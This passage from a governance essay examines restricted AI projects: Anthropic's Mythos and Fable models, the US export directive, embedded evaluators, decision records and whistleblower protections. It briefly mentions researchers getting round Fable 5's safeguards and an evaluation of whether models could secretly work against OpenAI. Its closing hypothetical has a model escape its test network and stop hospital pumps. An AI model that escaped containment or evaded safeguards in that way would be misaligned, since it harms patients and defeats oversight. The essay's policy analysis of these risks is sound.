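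Another complaint in the same article is that Anthropic published its successes without the rate of false alarms. Contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of the 198 cases they reviewed, but this doesn't show how often the unfiltered model flagged sound code. With that rate, the public could have judged how dangerous the model was, and publishing it wouldn't have helped anyone attack a particular system, so Anthropic could have disclosed more.

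The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more generally against restriction. It cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic similarly expected other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months. The paper argues that governments should spend more on repairing weak systems and less on controlling access, but concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos.

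A limit that lasts less than a year can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that the hard part was now checking, reporting and repairing so many.

### The US directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

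Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

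Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The government also had some reason to act quickly, because it couldn't immediately tell whether the method would unlock worse behaviour, and a short suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the model would return as soon as possible (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

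The order still does poorly on most of the five questions, and Glasswing does somewhat better:

| Question | Project Glasswing, April | US directive, June |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is sensitive? | The ability to find and exploit software flaws | Not specified in the letter |
| From whom? | Everyone except about 50 organisations | All foreign nationals, in practice everyone |
| For how long? | Until Anthropic had better safeguards; no date | No date given; it lasted 18 days |
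| Who agreed? | Anthropic, which was in talks with US officials | The Department of Commerce, using existing powers |
| Would a narrower limit do? | For general use, probably: Fable 5 had the same underlying model with stronger safeguards | Yes: Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases |

Nationality was an especially poor way to decide who was dangerous, because the order covered a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal. The Department of Commerce can reply that Congress openly gave it the power to control exports, which is the kind of general approval Thompson requires. That is a reasonable defence of some export controls, but a weaker one for an order that, in practice, withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people without a public explanation.

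Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to use a clear and fair process set out in law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted a fixed review process instead of case-by-case decisions.

### What has changed since

The government eased the order in stages. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that on 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 returned the next day.

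As its relationship with the government became calmer, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised the government more early access to new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of these methods with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposed to score how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's own findings would give the Amazon method a low score for what it adds to existing tools. A shared scale could make the next restriction more proportionate, especially if outsiders can check the scores.

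Access for defenders has widened too. In August Anthropic made Mythos 5's security abilities available through more partners, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it moved the members of Project Glasswing into an expanded scheme with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels:

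| Level | Who can apply | Main use | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Finding and checking flaws, responding to attacks | None for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

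This is a clear improvement on April. An independent researcher can apply, applicants know what evidence to send, and anyone Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days. But they apply to the same company, which can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level, so a European grid operator that wants this access depends on a government Europeans didn't elect.

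Government rules are still less open than they could be. A White House executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, with a classified threshold for deciding which models qualify. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the European Union, where published law sets out when officials may demand access to a model. The US government could reasonably hide the test questions, since developers might train their models to pass, but its reason for hiding which kinds of ability trigger a review is less clear. The companies and agencies that handled December's cryptography findings also did not say when their secrecy would end.

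None of these arrangements gives ordinary people a part in the decisions, even where they could safely have one. Without seeing any of the software flaws, a citizens' assembly could have decided in April whether hospitals should get help before banks, how many places to reserve for poorer countries, and how long Anthropic could restrict the model before it had to ask again.

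## Keeping a restricted project answerable

Suppose a government pays a frontier developer to build an AI system that finds weaknesses in hospital equipment, such as the pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins. Only the model's weights and the weaknesses that manufacturers haven't repaired yet need to be secret. The project's purpose, budget and director's name can all be public.

A citizens' assembly that met in the open couldn't examine the most sensitive work, but other arrangements can do parts of its job:

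| Arrangement | What it keeps of disclosure | What it keeps of public participation |
|---|---|---|
| Public debate on principles before the work begins | The project's purpose and limits | A real say, but only on questions that people can foresee |
| Outsiders with security clearance | Full details, for a few people | A few members of the public can question the work |
| A legislative committee in closed session | Whatever officials tell the committee | An indirect say, through elected members |
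| Outside evaluators inside the developer | Expert findings, minus redactions | None |
| A decision record with a public summary | Who decided, and whether anyone objected | None directly, but people learn whom to question |
| A fixed date for release | Nearly everything, late | A verdict after the event |
| Protected channels for dissent | Problems that managers would prefer not to report | A voice for staff only |

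These arrangements fail in different ways, so a project needs several of them.

### Debating the principles first

The public can debate what a restricted project is for and what it must never do before the work begins, because there is little to steal yet. For example, people could decide whether the government must always tell a manufacturer about a dangerous weakness in its pump, or may keep the weakness secret to use against an enemy.

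Responsible innovation in defence has come closest to trying this. *Responsible Innovation in Quantum Technologies applied to Defence and National Security* (Inglesant, Jirotka and Hartswood, 2018) describes a workshop held in Oxford in October 2016. More than thirty people from defence and security organisations, universities and industry met to discuss quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to build better sensors, computers and communications. They heard about the AREA framework, then split into six groups to discuss access, trust and social change. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there.

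Participants in the workshop raised serious questions without needing secret details. One speaker pointed out that a gravity sensor good enough to find submarines could upset a balance of power that depends on neither side being certain what the other is doing.

But the Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they hear as long as they don't identify who said it, so it doesn't solve the problem of discussing classified work. The workshop also brought together specialists, and Inglesant and colleagues recommended dialogue with the public as a further step. They don't report that any defence programme changed course as a result of the workshop, so it shows that defence officials will discuss the ethics of their work with outsiders, but not that outsiders can influence that work.

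Eight years later, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, made a broader case for the approach. They argue that we can't judge whether a particular use of a technology is right just by calling the technology "dual-use", meaning both civilian and military. A quantum device that navigates without satellites, for instance, could guide warplanes, but it could also protect airliners from interference with satellite navigation. Sweden recorded 7,332 cases of such interference around the Baltic in 2025 by September. They would rather ask how to make decisions about such a device, who should make them and who should answer for them. They also point out that governments fund much of this research and so have some leverage over it.

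Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens want developers to consult, at every stage, the people a technology may affect. They don't explain how to do this when those people aren't allowed to know what the project is doing, and they leave open whether responsible innovation needs adapting for military work. That is a large gap, since secrecy is the main difference between defence and civilian work.

One encouraging example is the open competition that NIST, the US standards institute, ran for eight years to find encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Anyone could attack the candidates, and in 2022 two researchers broke one of them, SIKE, on an ordinary computer before people depended on it. Openness made the resulting encryption safer, even though armies and spies had an obvious interest in it.

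Early public debate about a principle fails if officials later interpret that principle in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress openly passed a law that let officials demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a court that met in secret accepted that the law allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public had debated the law without knowing it would be interpreted this way. A project that keeps its methods secret should still publish how it interprets its rules.

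### Outsiders with security clearance

A government can also vet a few outsiders, show them everything relevant and let them publish their conclusions without the secret details. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents that revealed the phone records programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member US body with access to classified material, then examined it. In January 2014 the majority concluded that the programme lacked a proper legal basis. The board had found no terrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

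Public knowledge of the programme helped, because people were waiting for the board's answer. A cleared panel will find it much harder to make officials listen if the public has never heard of what it is examining. The panel's members may also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to take most formal actions.

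Governments usually give such roles to lawyers and other experts, but ordinary people can keep secrets too. In 2014 and 2015, London jurors heard much of the evidence against Erol Incedal, a terrorism suspect, in closed court, and the judge warned them that they could go to prison for revealing it. A lottery could likewise fill some seats on a cleared panel for the pump project. But a juror's service ends after one case, while panel members might have to keep quiet for years.

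Vetting would make the panel less representative. If 15% of candidates were born abroad, and vetting rejected half of them but only a tenth of everyone else, the foreign-born share of those who passed would be about 9%. Quotas could restore the share, but the organisers would still be choosing from the half of foreign-born candidates that officials found acceptable.

The members may also start to see the project as insiders do, because they can discuss it only with insiders. Short terms would help prevent this. The panel should also have the right to publish, without anyone's approval, how its members voted and how many of its questions officials refused to answer, since this information wouldn't help anyone attack a pump.

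### Legislators behind closed doors

A legislative committee has two advantages over a panel. Its members are elected, and it can help cut off funding. It can hear secret evidence from officials in a closed session, but that is not enough if members can't get help to understand it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney about another secret surveillance programme. The programme continued despite his complaint that he could not properly evaluate it because the rules prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers.

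Members may also understand a problem but be unable to tell the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so. A committee that oversees the pump project therefore needs its own technical staff with security clearances and a procedure for publishing something when officials object.

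Legislators can also meet in private when they have little to protect. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked him that June to open the discussions to the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they complain that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not watch, and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. The resulting report emphasised funding and mentioned data centres once. In the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

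Hickok and Rotenberg believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. It may have, but Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and nobody can tell how the bills would have done after public hearings. Their comparison with the commission on the September 2001 attacks is more persuasive. That commission held public hearings even though it dealt with terrorism and intelligence. Similarly, a committee could discuss the pump project's budget and purpose in public, and meet in private only to discuss the unrepaired weaknesses.

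### Evaluators inside the developer

Outside evaluators can work inside a company, with access to its systems and staff, and report on what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to have independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

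The companies then had to negotiate what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic appeared more flexible.

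The agreements that followed differ considerably:

| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and Apollo Research, November | OpenAI and Transluce, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
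| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data, records and researchers | Selected models, tests, documents and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

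NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what is behind it. This is a good rule because readers learn when a missing passage matters. However, METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

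OpenAI's terms are weaker. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners, which also include METR and Goodfire, but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. METR's first assessment covers only one large training run. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. OpenAI describes these as initial assessments, so the access may widen.

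Evaluators can publish criticism of a company that gives them access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with non-public access and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

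Financial independence is harder to secure. Anthropic named Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than a non-profit that funds its own work, though Faculty may still do excellent work.

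Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC story, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't settle the matter, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

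Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that even a well-informed evaluator is only an auditor. A bank supervisor, by contrast, doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can move from asking questions to giving orders, and can ultimately freeze a product. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside test environments.

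A supervisor with the power to stop a project may fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Evaluators and supervisors also don't, by themselves, give the public a way to participate. For the pump project, the cleared panel could send questions to the evaluators, who would have to answer them in their report.

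### A decision record with a public summary

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies and governments record every consequential decision about a frontier system before they act on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, whether anyone could still stop and undo it, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence.

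Suppose the director of the pump project decides on 4 May to let the model test pumps in an empty hospital ward:

| Part of the record | What the supervisor reads | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test logs, including two unrepaired weaknesses | Nothing until 4 November, while manufacturers repair the pumps |
| Challenge | The name of an engineer who wanted two more weeks of tests, and the engineer's reasons | Somebody objected in advance |
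| Decision | The director's written answer to the engineer | The director's name, and the fact that she overrode the objection |
| Way back | Staff can disconnect the model within a minute, and practised doing so on 1 May | Nothing |
| Outcome | The full log of the test | The test ended without an accident |

The supervisor keeps the engineer's name confidential so that objecting doesn't end a career. The director's name is public because she had the authority to say no. If the test goes badly, reviewers should ask whether she considered the evidence and answered the objection, not blame her merely for the result. Otherwise directors would avoid even sensible decisions that might look bad later.

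The record improves disclosure a lot with few drawbacks, and a company could start keeping one without waiting for a law or for its competitors. It fails if staff write down the challenge after the decision, or if nothing happens when a director ignores a good objection. It also fails if only the final release counts as "consequential", because many earlier choices may have made that release inevitable.

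Even a record that leaves out what was decided can reveal something. If a secret laboratory suddenly makes thirty decisions in one week, a rival may guess that it has made a breakthrough. The project could hide the timing by publishing its summaries once a month. A project whose existence is secret can't publish them at all, so the rule works only for shallow secrecy. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

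They want companies to publish, alongside the record, how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each. After two years, the company has finished six models and the team has checked three. A slow review isn't necessarily a good one, but people can see from the comparison that the company is building on work that nobody outside it has examined. The company should say in advance which checks it must complete before it starts the next model.

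### A fixed date for release

Setting a date for releasing restricted information gives decision-makers a reason to act as if the public were watching, because the public will eventually see what they did. Different information needs different dates. The pump project could publish each weakness 90 days after repairing it, test results after a year, and meeting minutes after five years, though the weights might never be safe to publish.

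A disclosure date is less reliable if the rules make it easy to postpone. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all the government's records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017, unless the president certified that the harm from a particular release outweighed the public interest. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed some of the records, and the government was still releasing large numbers of them in 2025, by which time most of the officials who might have had to explain their actions were dead.

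People who benefit from a delay shouldn't grant it. For the pump project, the director could ask the cleared panel for an extension, one document at a time, and the panel would have to publish its reasons. If the panel didn't reply, the document would come out on the original date. Five years is also short enough for the public to hold a director to account, and perhaps to change a project that is still running.

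### Protecting people who object

Employees often see a problem before any evaluator or legislator does. California's SB 53 protects those at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

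An engineer outside the safety team, or a contractor, has to rely on more general laws. These laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but a dangerous decision about AI may be legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. In the European Union, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

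The gaps are larger for classified work. US law generally protects federal employees who report concerns involving classified information to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, but not those who tell the public. In the intelligence agencies, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back past the deadline. Congress received it in late September, after the inspector general had told its intelligence committees about it.

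An agency can also punish people by taking away the security clearances they need to do their jobs. Rules forbid doing this in retaliation, but courts rarely question clearance decisions, so enforcement depends largely on the branch of government that made the decision.

Federal law protects many government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that an employee may struggle to prove such a danger from AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. She suggests considering a law that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also unclear whether existing law protects people who use an agency's official dissent channel.

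She recommends a channel modelled on the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, considers a technical objection. The objector can appeal against the result and, in the AGI project she describes, could stay anonymous by sending a representative. This is better than a suggestion box because somebody has to decide who is right. But if only three engineers know about a weakness in a pump, sending a representative won't keep the objector anonymous for long.

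Staff can also object publicly without revealing secrets. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They revealed nothing that would help a rival, and a group that large is harder to punish than one person. Less than seven weeks later, the heads of several leading companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, though the letter may not have persuaded them.

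The letter reached the public at once, whereas Szilard's petition of 1945 went through official channels and stayed secret for years. But this kind of dissent suits broad questions, such as the pace of development. An engineer who thinks the director is about to make a mistake in a hospital ward can't collect a thousand signatures, and couldn't explain the problem to most of the people who might sign.

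### Two designs for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these arrangements in a plan for a single US government project to build AGI, though she doesn't argue that the government should start such a project. Under her plan, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block new training runs and uses of a model inside the project. The board would require a safety case at several checkpoints, such as before training and before internal use, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

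A special inspector general could check whether the project followed its own rules. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the sensitive parts within 60 days. A similar arrangement would preserve a good deal of disclosure, but it would depend on the president leaving the inspector general in place. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Defense Department's.

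The plan offers much less public participation. Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts on the board because it would judge technical safety, and she leaves decisions about strategy to other parts of the government. That division makes sense for questions such as whether a test was adequate, but the board would also set the level of risk the project may impose on everyone else. A panel of citizens with security clearances could propose that level in advance, and the experts could decide whether a model stayed within it.

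In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would instead leave the work to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and might place representatives inside them, but would promise not to seize them. Shareholders would receive some of the profits and have some say in how the companies behaved. Bostrom hopes this would give rival countries less reason to race or to sabotage the work.

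He argues that this would be fairer to the world than a project owned by one country. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If a share *s* of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *s*. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. He estimates that stock ownership worldwide scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

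The comparison is a useful reminder that a democratic American project would exclude nearly everyone on Earth. But it measures only ownership, and control could be much less equal. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. A founder with 1,000 of the latter would have as many votes as a million people with one ordinary share each. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. Charities or governments could also buy shares for them.

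Investors are also a poor substitute for the public because a late release costs them money. A patient connected to a drug pump has an interest in its safety whether or not she owns shares in the company that tests it.

### The pump project over five years

Suppose the pump project adopts most of these arrangements. Before it begins, a citizens' assembly decides that the government must tell manufacturers about every weakness within seven days and may never use one against an enemy. A panel with security clearance has twelve members: eight chosen by lottery, two nurses and two people from patients' groups. The panel can suspend a test for 30 days. The legislature funds the project two years at a time.

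In the fourteenth month, the model gets out of its test network and into the systems of a working hospital, where it stops 40 pumps for six minutes. Nurses restart them, and nobody dies.

| | The public sees | The cleared panel sees | The legislature sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | The purpose, budget, rules, release dates and names of the director and panel | The full test plan and the security arrangements | The contract and detailed costs in closed session; everything else in an open hearing |
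| After the incident | Within three days: what happened, how many pumps stopped, who approved the test, whether anyone had objected, and when the next statement is due | The logs, the weakness and the objection, followed by the evaluators' full report | The same report in closed session, with cleared engineers to explain it; the director's evidence in public, except for the weakness |
| Five years on | Test results, minutes, decision records, the panel's votes and the repaired weaknesses | Everything still secret, with the reasons for each request to extend the secrecy | A full account of the costs and results before an open vote on whether to continue |

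After the incident, the public statement shouldn't name the pump model until the manufacturer has repaired it, but every hospital using it needs a private warning the same day. The patients whose pumps stopped should also hear more than the public, because they may need medical checks. The panel suspends further tests, and the legislature holds back the next payment until the evaluators have finished. The public summary already showed that an engineer had objected to the test, so journalists know what to ask the director.

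The arrangements could still fail. The director might call the incident a network fault and never report it. The hospital's nurses would be the best protection against that, since they work for someone else and saw the pumps stop. The panel might also be too impressed by the engineers to suspend anything, but its published votes would at least show that it had never voted for a suspension.

After five years, one type of pump remains dangerous because its manufacturer has gone bankrupt and some hospitals can't afford replacements. The director asks to keep all the project's test results secret for another ten years. The panel grants one more year for that pump's results only, and the project publishes the rest on schedule.
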